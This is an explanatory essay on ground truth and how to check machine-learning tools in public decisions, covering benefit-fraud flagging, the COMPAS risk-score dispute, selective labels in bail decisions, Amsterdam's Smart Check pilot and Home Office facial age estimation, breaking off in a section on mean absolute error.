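# Ground truth and the epistemic authority of AI systems in public decision-making

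## What ground truth is and how a machine's output is checked against it

Ground truth is the record of the facts, obtained independently of a system, against which people check the system's output. The term comes from aerial survey and is now standard in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn tasks from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It matters to governments because public bodies use such programs to estimate people's ages, select benefit claims for review, summarise asylum interviews and sort the public's views on a proposal. An official who accepts one of these outputs grants the program some epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose judgement others have good reason to accept in place of their own. That reason must include the program usually being right, and someone can find out how often it is right only by comparing its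 outputs with ground truth.

A machine's output is sometimes easy to check. If a program estimates that a boy is 19 and his birth certificate shows that he is 16, the program is wrong by three years. Checking is harder when the truth is unrecorded or known only for some cases. A boy who has crossed several borders may have no birth certificate, a benefits office may know the facts only about the claimants it chose to investigate, and no register records what the public thinks of a bypass. It helps to understand the easy case first, because the hard ones depart from it.

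### From fields to datasets

Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched dictionaries, newspapers and CIA files for the origin of the phrase. The oldest use he cites, in a poem of 1833, means a fundamental truth. The technical sense appears in American military papers on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. A footnote in one explains it as finding out what conditions on the ground really are, to support sensors carried by aircraft. Another requires hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs of the target, airport logs and an analysis of every exposed material. Civilian scientists were using the phrase by 1965.

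NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) describes a test site in the lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas where ground parties measured crops and soil while an aircraft passed overhead, and kept in touch with it by radio. The aircraft's thermal film showed only lighter and darker patches. To turn these into temperatures, the ground parties measured the temperatures of a highway, a reservoir, some bare soil and a set of painted plywood panels at about the time of the flight, and plotted them against the density of the film at the same spots. They then used the curve to read temperatures off the rest of the image.

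Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, describes how researchers at Purdue University checked their interpretations of aerial crop images. When two patches of the same crop looked different, the team guessed at a cause and then asked the agronomist in charge of the plot whether the guess was right. For soil moisture, a delay of a day or two between the flight and the ground measurement could cause serious errors, and for water temperature two hours was critical. Hoffer disliked the term "ground truth" because mistakes in the field sometimes made it false, and he preferred "surface observations".

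Ground truth entered machine learning through the computer classification of satellite images. Joyce (1978), in *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, gives instructions for a NASA land survey in Mississippi. Field staff picked sites whose vegetation they knew, so that a computer could use them as training samples to classify everything else. Field observations now served to train the computer as well as to check its output. Tollmann (2024) observes in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* that "ground" became a metaphor in later machine learning, since engineers validate a model against a dataset and no longer against the surface of the earth.

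An engineer who downloads a dataset usually has nothing else to check it against, whereas a surveyor who doubted a reading could go back to the field. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a collection of mushroom descriptions from 1981 that researchers still use to test classification programs. Its compiler grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This was prudent, but he didn't record which ones they were, so nobody can now tell them apart from the mushrooms known to be poisonous.

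### Labels, and what they are evidence of

A label is the answer attached to one case in a dataset and treated as correct, such as "poisonous", "face" or "claim paid in error". Engineers usually split the labelled cases at random into a training set, which they use to build the program, and a test set, which they keep back to check it. They keep the test set back because a program can score well on cases it has already seen by memorising them. If test cases accidentally get into the training data, which is known as data leakage, the score is very weak evidence of how well the program handles new cases.

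None of this guarantees that the labels are true. Woodhouse proposes that people in his field read "ground truth" as shorthand for what measurement scientists call an accepted reference value, which in practice means a value obtained by a method with much less uncertainty than the one under test. A thermometer in the reservoir can still be wrong, but its reading is much less uncertain than a temperature estimated from a shade of grey on film.

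Expert agreement is often the best evidence of ground truth, but later facts can overturn it. In medicine the two are easily confused. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who build medical AI. For many of them, the ground truth was whatever a doctor had written about an image. One pointed out that as long as the doctor's reading is the standard, the machine cannot be better than the doctor. If it spots a tumour that the radiologist missed, the test counts this as a mistake. A team working on breast cancer therefore gave less weight to the reading made at screening than to whether the woman had cancer five years later.

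The term applies even more loosely to chatbots. Much of their training uses ordinary text without labels, and developers then adjust the program according to which of its answers people prefer. Högberg and colleagues cite an early case in which OpenAI used 40 contractors for this work on its model GPT-3. OpenAI warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect. Even with a larger and more varied panel, a ranking would still record which answer somebody liked better, and people can prefer a fluent answer that is false.

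A benchmark score measures how closely a program's outputs match the labels in one test set, and it can change without anyone having learned more about the world. Högberg and colleagues describe a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and was right 74% of the time. Its makers merged the 14 types into 5, retrained the program on the same pixels, and got 92%. The new version is better for choosing where to land a rover only if the mission doesn't need the distinctions its makers dropped.

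### What a check needs

To check a system, someone has to specify which fact its output is about, establish that fact independently of the system, test the system on cases like those it will handle in use, and decide how to count errors. Suppose a benefits office that has wrongly paid 200 of its 10,000 claims buys a tool that flags claims for review.

The office first has to define "paid wrongly". It must decide whether an overpayment of one pound counts, and whether its own clerical errors count as well as claimants' false statements. Then it needs reviewers who check the original documents without knowing which claims the tool flagged, since a reviewer who has seen the flag may look for something to justify it. According to *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, a study of satellite mapping for siting nuclear power plants, the key factor in any assessment of accuracy is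 the method used to determine the ground truth independently of the data under test.

Suppose the reviewers check all 10,000 claims and judge each one correctly. They find that the tool flagged 160 of the 200 bad claims and 980 of the 9,800 good ones.

| | Paid wrongly | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

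The 980 correct claims that the tool flagged are false positives, and the 40 bad claims that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are bad, here 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. Engineers usually report it with recall, the share of bad claims that the tool flagged, here 160 out of 200, or 80%.

So a tool that catches four errors in five is wrong about six of every seven people it flags. Good claims outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the good claims produces far more flags than catching most of the bad ones. The tool may still be useful, since one in seven of its flags is right, while an office picking claims at random would find an error only 2% of the time. But a caseworker who treats a flag as a finding of guilt will usually be mistaken. False negatives fall on public funds, while false positives fall on claimants who did nothing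 wrong.

Measuring only overall accuracy can hide all this. Across flagged and unflagged claims, the tool is correct on 8,980 out of 10,000, or just under 90%. A tool that never flagged anything would be correct on 98% of them.

The choice of test cases can hide it too. If the supplier had tested the tool on 10,000 claims, half of them bad, perhaps because bad claims were easy to collect from old investigations, the same error rates would have produced flags on 4,000 bad claims and 500 good ones. The brochure would then have reported a precision of 89%. NASA's planners had a similar worry in 1967 when they asked for sites with representative soil and plants. Högberg and colleagues report a recent case from medical imaging, in which undocumented processing had made a public collection of MRI scans easier to work with than real ones. A model's performance fell by 47% when researchers applied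 it to newly collected scans.

Finally, reviewers make mistakes. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) uses simulations to show that errors in the reference data can make a program's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy, and also examines how common each class of case is. At the benefits office, good claims far outnumber bad ones, so if reviewers wrongly marked 2% of the good claims as bad, they would add 196 false errors to the 200 real ones. A perfect tool that flagged only the 200 real errors would then appear to miss almost half of the 396 recorded errors.

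### How people make a ground truth

The fullest account of where labels come from is by Florian Jaton, a sociologist who joined a European computer science laboratory for two years from November 2013. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) follows three researchers there who were building a program for saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a photograph that catch a viewer's eye.

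People disagree more about what catches the eye than about what counts as a face or a car, and for years this left saliency research with no ground truth and little activity. In 2007 another team narrowed the question to which single object stands out most. From 130,099 pictures they kept the 20,840 that in their view contained only one such object. Three people then drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and the team kept only the pictures whose rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common. Nine more people labelled 5,000 of the remaining pictures. This selection removed much of the disagreement that made saliency hard before anyone tested a program on the data.

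The three researchers Jaton studied wanted a program that could handle cluttered pictures and faces, so they had to make their own ground truth. They gathered 800 images, 632 of which included people's faces. They talked about avoiding pictures of well-known basketball players, because someone who recognised a player might mark him for that reason. They hired thirty online workers through a service that cost about $950. The workers drew tens of thousands of rectangles on the images, and the researchers spent a week tracing exact outlines by hand. They built the program on 250 of the images and tested it on the rest, where it performed better than all the published programs they compared it with.

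In June 2014 a major conference rejected their paper, chiefly because they had tested the program only on their own ground truth. One of the three told Jaton that testing on the older datasets would have made no sense because they contained hardly any faces. Jaton adds that the program would have lost to the programs built for those datasets. He concludes that engineers can rank two programs only if both derive from the same ground truth or very similar ones; otherwise the programs are just different. That seems right, but the reviewers also had a point. A program can do well on its own team's ground truth for reasons that have little to do with its ability, and testing it on someone else's labels is one of the few protections against this. A year later the team submitted the same program and data to a smaller conference, presented the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize.

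Jaton has since continued to make this argument. In *Groundwork for AI* (2023), he discusses a benchmark for personalised cancer immunotherapy. According to Högberg and colleagues' summary, researchers kept using it despite doubts about its accuracy because they had no other that worked. In a 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, he calls ground-truth datasets and the algorithms that result from them "limited and arbitrary".

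### Whether a constructed label can be correct

The claim that ground truth is arbitrary could mean that people choose what to label, which cases to include, what categories to use and whom to ask, and that other choices would have produced a different dataset and a different program. It could also mean, more strongly, that no label is more correct than any other. The word "arbitrary" suggests the stronger reading, as does the argument by Högberg and colleagues that making a ground truth is interpretative and contingent "and therefore subjective".

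Every case above supports the modest reading, from the discarded photographs to the merged Martian terrains. The strong reading does not follow from these cases, and several of them count against it. Whoever compiled the mushroom data could have used three classes instead of two, but death caps would be poisonous under any choice of classes. The 47% fall in performance on new MRI scans is a warning only if the new scans are a better guide than the old ones to how the model will perform in a hospital. The developers Högberg interviewed also routinely ranked their labels. One trusted pathologists over radiologists on the same case, and another cited studies in which one hospital's judgements were, at the extreme, four times as accurate as another's. They may have misjudged particular hospitals, but comparing hospitals' accuracy makes sense only if there are facts for their judgements to match.

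The strong reading comes closest to being true for saliency, because a saliency label has nothing to match beyond the viewers' reactions. Even there, a label recording that most people look first at the lamppost is false if most people look first at the dog. Labellers cannot settle whose attention should count by looking harder, and some questions that governments put to machines cannot be settled that way either.

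The benefits office's reviewers could find the fact they needed and had time to look for it. In real offices, checking is often harder. They may check against a proxy, a record that stands in for the fact, such as an arrest for an offence. The fact may exist but be hidden, like the age of a boy without papers. People may disagree about the right answer, such as whether a summary of an asylum interview kept the parts that mattered. Checking may also take too much work, since an office that reopens all 10,000 claims does the work it bought the tool to avoid.

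A machine's epistemic authority depends on checking its output, because its track record is the main reason for people who did not help design it to accept its judgement over their own. Accountability is an obligation to explain a decision to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It also depends on checking, because that body can do little about an error that nobody can show.

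## When the recorded outcome is not the fact it stands for

The benefits office in the earlier example could reopen a claim and find out whether it had paid too much. But a criminal court cannot look up whether a man it released has committed another crime, only whether the police have arrested him. A hospital has records of what its patients' care has cost, but not of how much care they need. Arrests and costs are proxies for reoffending and need. A system's score against a proxy can therefore overstate or understate how accurate it is about the fact itself.

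### What a measure captures

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies to machine learning the distinction between a construct and a measure of it, which psychologists and education researchers have long used. A construct is a quality nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are related. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures what people say it measures. It is reliable if it gives similar answers when the construct has not changed. One program rated a New York teacher by changes in his pupils' test scores, and gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. He had taught for more than 26 years and his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much in one year, so the program was unreliable.

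A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Many of the programs that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care predict what each patient will cost, assuming that the patients who cost the most need the most care. But cost also depends on whether a patient can get to a doctor. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. The program could have predicted costs perfectly and still underestimated Black patients' needs, so no test against cost records would have caught the error.

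A record can also mislead when every entry in it is true. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a rolling month. Human Rights Watch gave the example of someone who receives £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April. Each payment is a real monthly wage, but the system could count them as £2,000 for one month and cut the benefit.

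Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The measure should look plausible, cover the whole construct and nothing else, agree with measures researchers have already validated, and not track a different quality. It should also predict related facts that its designers did not build into it, and support what people already have good reason to believe about the construct. The seventh kind is evidence about what happens when an institution uses the measure. Checking a program against a test set covers very little of this. Agreement with a second tool adds little if both tools rest on the same proxy.

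Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and a proxy can still be good enough to use if the size and direction of its error are known. Arrest records are harder to use because the size of their error varies from place to place.

### Two districts and one perfect tool

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people on probation, and 100 in each commit an offence during the year. The police arrest 50 of the offenders in the first district and 25 in the second. For simplicity, assume they arrest no one who is innocent.

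A tool now flags exactly the 100 offenders in each district. But a tester who has only the arrest records must count every flagged person without an arrest as a false positive, and so reports a precision of 50% in the first district and 25% in the second. The tester would probably conclude that the tool is mediocre and that it treats people in the second district unfairly.

An engineer then builds a replacement from the arrest records. The new tool estimates that 5% of people on probation in the first district are a risk and 2.5% in the second, when the true figure is 10% in both. If policing stays the same, next year's arrests will match its forecasts in each district. Statisticians would call it well calibrated, which means that among people given a certain risk, about that share go on to have the recorded outcome. The new tool therefore scores better against arrests than the original,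 which was accurate.

These arrest rates are close to real ones. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. In the Nashville area, 54% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 26% in Memphis, in the same state.

### The COMPAS dispute

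The best-known argument about a risk tool relied almost entirely on arrest records. COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, gives a defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports results for 7,214 defendants and treats any score above "low" as a flag.

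| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision of the flags | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score. Among those who did, white defendants were more likely to get a low one. Northpointe replied by citing the last row, which shows that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for either group. It argued that the score therefore meant the same thing for both.

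Several researchers then showed that no tool could satisfy both sides unless the groups had the same rate of new arrests or the tool made no errors. The reason is arithmetical. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 new arrests in one and 400 in the other, and a tool that catches 70% of the people arrested in each group with a precision of 60%. In the first group it correctly flags 350 people, so at 60% precision it must flag 583 in all, and 233 of those flags fall on the 500 people with no new arrest. That is a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group it correctly flags 280 people out of 467, and the other 187 flags fall on 600 people, a rate of 31%. In general, if *p* is the share of the group with a new arrest,

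false positive rate = recall × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision.

If recall and precision are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false positive rate. Jacobs and Wallach say the two sides were really disagreeing about what fairness is, and the formula supports this. Further measurement of COMPAS could not have settled which row of the table mattered more.

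Better measurement could have changed the data in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica mistakenly dropped people with less than two years of records if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that this inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

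A correction of that kind still uses arrests as the outcome. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, as ProPublica quotes it, the score predicts a new "offense", but both the company's own validation study and ProPublica's analysis used arrests. The false positives in ProPublica's table include 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS flagged and the police did not arrest again. Some of them presumably committed offences without being caught, and some of the people the police did arrest were presumably innocent. The dispute was supposed to be about false positive rates for offending, but nobody knows those rates because nobody knows how many people fall into either group.

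Arrest data can overstate a racial group's share of offending for some crimes and understate it for others. Jacobs and Wallach write that COMPAS, by using arrests as a proxy, can only make racist policing worse. That may well hold for drug and traffic offences, where Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Among the violent crimes they studied, however, they found that robberies led to arrest in 36% of cases with a white offender and 19% with a Black one, and aggravated assaults in 62% and 44%. The gaps for murder and rape were small.

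Most of the difference came from geography. Memphis police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but they made few arrests overall, and the city accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data cannot separate these explanations or rule out that some forces failed to report incidents that led to no arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. The data also omits crimes that the police never heard about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

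Arrest records can understate a group's risk of committing assault and overstate its risk of committing drug offences, and this pattern can differ from one city to the next, so a single adjustment for race would not fix the problem. An engineer who used only arrest data to even out a tool's errors across groups could increase its errors about actual offending.

The dispute is now ten years old, and courts still use such tools. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes automated systems as increasingly influencing bail decisions. It also describes how little we can learn from testing them. Some defendants have no outcome, not even a misleading one, so the system's prediction for them can only be compared with a judge's decision.

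### Outcomes that a decision hides

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an institution knows the outcome only for the cases where it took a particular action, such as releasing the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan, and a tax office doesn't find out what an audit would have shown about the returns it didn't check.

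The missing outcomes do harm mainly because judges don't release people at random, so the released differ from the jailed. Judges base their choices partly on things that the file leaves out. Suppose they jail most young men with two previous convictions and release only the few whose families turn up in court. The records will show that young men with two convictions behave well on release. A program trained on records that include the convictions but not the families will predict that the whole group is safe to release.

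*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) offers a way around part of this problem. Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge jails 100 and releases 900, of whom 150 later commit a recorded crime. The strict judge jails 200 and releases 800, of whom 120 later commit a recorded crime.

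The researcher then has the program rank the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and removes the 100 ranked most dangerous, as if the court had jailed them too. That leaves 800 people free, the same number the strict judge released. Because the lenient judge actually released the 100, the records show what they did, and the researcher never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If 45 of those 100 committed crimes, using the program would have resulted in 105 crimes, compared with 120 under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail.

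The comparison depends on three assumptions. Cases must have been assigned to judges at random, or the two lists will differ for other reasons. The lenient judge must be about as good as the strict one at spotting danger that the file doesn't show, since the program inherits the lenient judge's first 100 choices. And judges must affect crime only by deciding who goes free. That is doubtful where courts use money bail, because the judge sets an amount that the defendant may or may not pay, and the debt may change how the defendant behaves.

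The method also cannot test a program that releases people whom every judge would jail. It works only for programs that jail more people than the lenient judge did. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that in a simulation their program could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no rise in crime. The second figure is more attractive to a reformer but harder to trust, because it depends on releasing many people whom judges had jailed and whose behaviour the researchers could only estimate.

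Kleinberg and colleagues considered the objection that judges may care about more than the overall crime rate. A judge might accept slightly more crime in return for less violence or smaller racial disparities in jail. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the share of African Americans and Hispanics in jail could fall as well. This is good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes. The researchers think one of these mistakes is treating irrelevant details as informative.

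Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, later used the chance assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct for Black and white defendants, including those in jail. They could then compare defendants of equal risk, and attributed two-thirds of the gap in New York City's release rates to unequal treatment of such defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out formally what differences between decision-makers can and cannot reveal, and mentions an extension of the bail method to immigrant detention.

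Where there is no lenient judge to learn from, researchers have tried filling in the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual statistical corrections assume every defendant had some chance of release, but the law makes some ineligible for bail. It proposes relying on the experts where they consistently agree. If judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, the program learns to treat that kind as dangerous. This is a reasonable way to build a cautious tool, but it can't be used to check the judges, because it assumes they are right whenever they are unanimous. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy* notes that all methods of filling in missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

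### Predictions that change the outcome

So far, no one has acted on the tool's predictions. Once an office does, the predictions begin to affect the records later used to test them.

In the example of the two districts, the tool built from arrest records rated the second district half as risky as the first. If the police chief responds by moving officers to the first district, arrests there might rise from 50 to 60 and fall from 25 to 15 in the second. The same 200 people offended, but the records now show a ratio of four to one. Anyone checking the tool against these records would conclude that it was right to rate the first district as riskier and, if anything, understated the difference. If an engineer retrains the tool on the new records, it will rate the second district a quarter as risky as the first, giving the chief a reason to move more officers.

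Acting on a good prediction can also make it look bad. If a court learns that a defendant is likely to miss a hearing and sends someone to drive him there, he turns up, and the tester records a false positive. Jacobs and Wallach report that in schools, ratings based on test scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test, which made the scores a worse measure of teaching.

A tester can avoid this problem by leaving the tool out of some decisions, preferably chosen at random, and comparing what happens with and without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, cites a similar study, which compared release decisions and misconduct under pretrial risk assessments with those under ordinary practice. Such a comparison tests whether the tool improved the court's decisions, which is usually what a government needs to know, but it doesn't establish whether the tool was right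 about any one defendant.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into nearly all of these difficulties with one program, Smart Check, and published enough for outsiders to follow what happened. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, a job caseworkers had done until then. They passed suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, call applicants in and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports the city's own figure that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

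The program learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its label, "investigation-worthy", recorded what city employees had concluded about applicants whom other city employees had already flagged. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that audited the program, says the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The label was therefore only a proxy for a wrong application, and the training data left out applications that caseworkers had not flagged, because nobody had investigated them. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications in their daily work.

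Before using the program on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city had decided that a fair program would wrongly flag the same share of applicants in each group. The program was unfair by that standard, because it wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by a different standard, which compares the share of each group's flags that are wrong. By that standard the program was biased against Dutch citizens, since 39.6% of their flags were wrong, compared with 33.3% for non-citizens.

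The city also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which few governments do. They too were biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the program, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the rest they did the opposite. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap for parents, a group the city had not examined, grew. In internal tests the program was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Reweighting added no new facts, however. If an investigator had been unfair to someone in 2018, the label still reflected that, even if it counted for less.

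The live pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, a flagged application went first to an enforcement worker, who judged whether it was worth investigating. If so, a colleague investigated it, and a third official made the decision. An unflagged application went to an income-support worker, who could still refer it for investigation.

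This arrangement gave applicants some protection, but it was a weak test of the program. The enforcement worker knew that the program had flagged the application, and an error the program missed would come to light only if someone else noticed it. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the program, but Lighthouse Reports says the program had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city unable to compare the two during the pilot.

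Even so, the results were disappointing. Smart Check led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers had been at finding applications that needed investigating. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra flags to the training data. Half the cases in it were suspicious, a much higher share than among real applications, so the program overestimated how many applications were suspicious. The city could have corrected for this by raising the score needed for a flag. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those in the training data, or investigators may have judged them differently. Chance may also have played a part, since 1,600 applications produce rather few wrong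 flags for each gender and nationality.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the program was not discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a program with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city abandoned the whole project in autumn 2024. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than a staff member at judging which applications need investigating.

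A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued in 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Others objected to any attempt to predict what individuals will do. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. He is right that stopping the experiment was also a choice. But the city's measurements of both the caseworkers and the program relied on the judgement of its own investigators, and provided little information about applications that nobody had looked into.

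### Checking claims at random

The remedy for selective labels is for the office to pick some claims at random and investigate them whatever the tool or the caseworker thinks. A random sample resembles the whole population of claims, including those nobody would have suspected. The office can then estimate how much error there is, how much of it the tool misses, and whether the tool misses more of it in one group than in another. Until 2007, Amsterdam had something even better than a sample, because its policy was to visit every applicant's home.

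The rarer bad claims are, the more random investigations an office needs to measure a tool's recall. The office in the earlier example has 10,000 claims, 200 of them bad, and its tool flags 160 of the bad ones. If the office investigates 1,000 claims at random, it will find about 20 bad ones, of which the tool will have flagged about 16. That suggests a recall of 80%, but with only 20 cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To get this rough estimate, the office will have investigated about 980 people who did nothing wrong. Comparing the tool's recall for men and women, or for different nationalities, would take several times as many investigations.

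An office can save effort by checking a large share of the flagged claims and a small share of the others, provided it knows each claim's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It still has to check some unflagged claims. In this example, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged claims are bad, so the office would find four or five by investigating 1,000 of them.

Random checks also burden the people investigated, who may have to hand over bank statements or wait longer for money they need, although nobody suspects them. This seems easier to defend than it sounds, because a lottery spreads the burden evenly and the office can make a random check much gentler than a fraud investigation. But a court can't reasonably release defendants by lottery when a judge believes they are dangerous, so researchers who study bail have to rely on the chance assignment of cases to judges.

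Random checks also don't fix a bad proxy. If investigators tend to mistake muddled forms for fraud, they will do so in a random sample too.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning model on Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that this was the only such model the department was using at the time, and that it was working on others for undeclared partners, self-employment and capital. Officials told MPs that the models only guided decisions. They also promised that analysts from outside the teams running the models would oversee checks for bias, and that the department would publish the results with its annual accounts.

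The department can check the advances model only against what it knows about advances. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, the department's most senior official told MPs in a letter of January 2026 that there was no formal programme of random enquiries into advances. The department put fraud in advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and at between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. The change may be a sign of better controls, as Beyond the Vote takes it to be, but the two ranges overlap and the second is almost as wide as the first. As long as the lower figure is zero, the department cannot say what share of the fraud its model catches. Analysts looking for bias would have the same trouble as Amsterdam's, because without random checks they can compare groups only among the claims that somebody chose to investigate.

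## When the fact exists but nobody can look it up

Every asylum seeker has a date of birth, but many reach Britain with no document to prove it. When a young man says he is 17 and an immigration officer doubts him, the officer has to decide whether to treat him as a child. To help officers decide, the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, is testing a program that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Testing runs through 2026, and the ministry plans to use the program at the border from 2027. Testers have to measure its accuracy on people whose ages they know, rather than on the asylum seekers whose ages are in doubt.

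Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, announced the plan in July 2025. EIN, an immigration law news service, reprints her statement to Parliament in *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*. She said the technology could produce an estimate "with a known degree of accuracy" for someone whose age is unknown or disputed. That is true only if accuracy measured on people whose ages are known carries over to people whose ages are not.

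The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide for the public, says that when someone claims to be a child, officers currently treat him as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" he is significantly over 18. If they doubt his claim but don't reach that conclusion, they treat him as a child and refer him to a local council, whose social workers look into his age. Officers would consult the facial age estimation program only when they doubted a claim, and would still make the decision themselves.

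Mistakes in either direction can do harm. If officers mistake a child for an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and can face detention and removal, as Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* describes. If they mistake an adult for a child, the adult may end up in a school or a children's home.

### Mean absolute error and the challenge age

To train the program, its developer collects photographs of people whose ages are on record and converts each face into a set of numbers. The program learns which patterns in the numbers go with which ages. Given a new photograph, it converts the face in the same way and returns an age, such as 19. Unlike facial recognition, it doesn't try to identify the person.

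The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated age and the true one. For *n* people,

mean absolute error = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) / *n*.

If the program estimates the ages of three people who are 17, 20 and 30 as 19, 19 and 33, its errors are two, one and three years, and its mean absolute error is two years.

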